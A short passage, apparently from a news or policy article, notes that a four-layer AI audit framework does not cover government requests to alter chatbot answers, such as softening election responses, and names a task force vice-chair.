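None of the four layers covers changes that a government requests. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works without ever learning that an official had asked the company to soften its chatbot's answers about an election. One of the task force's vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.
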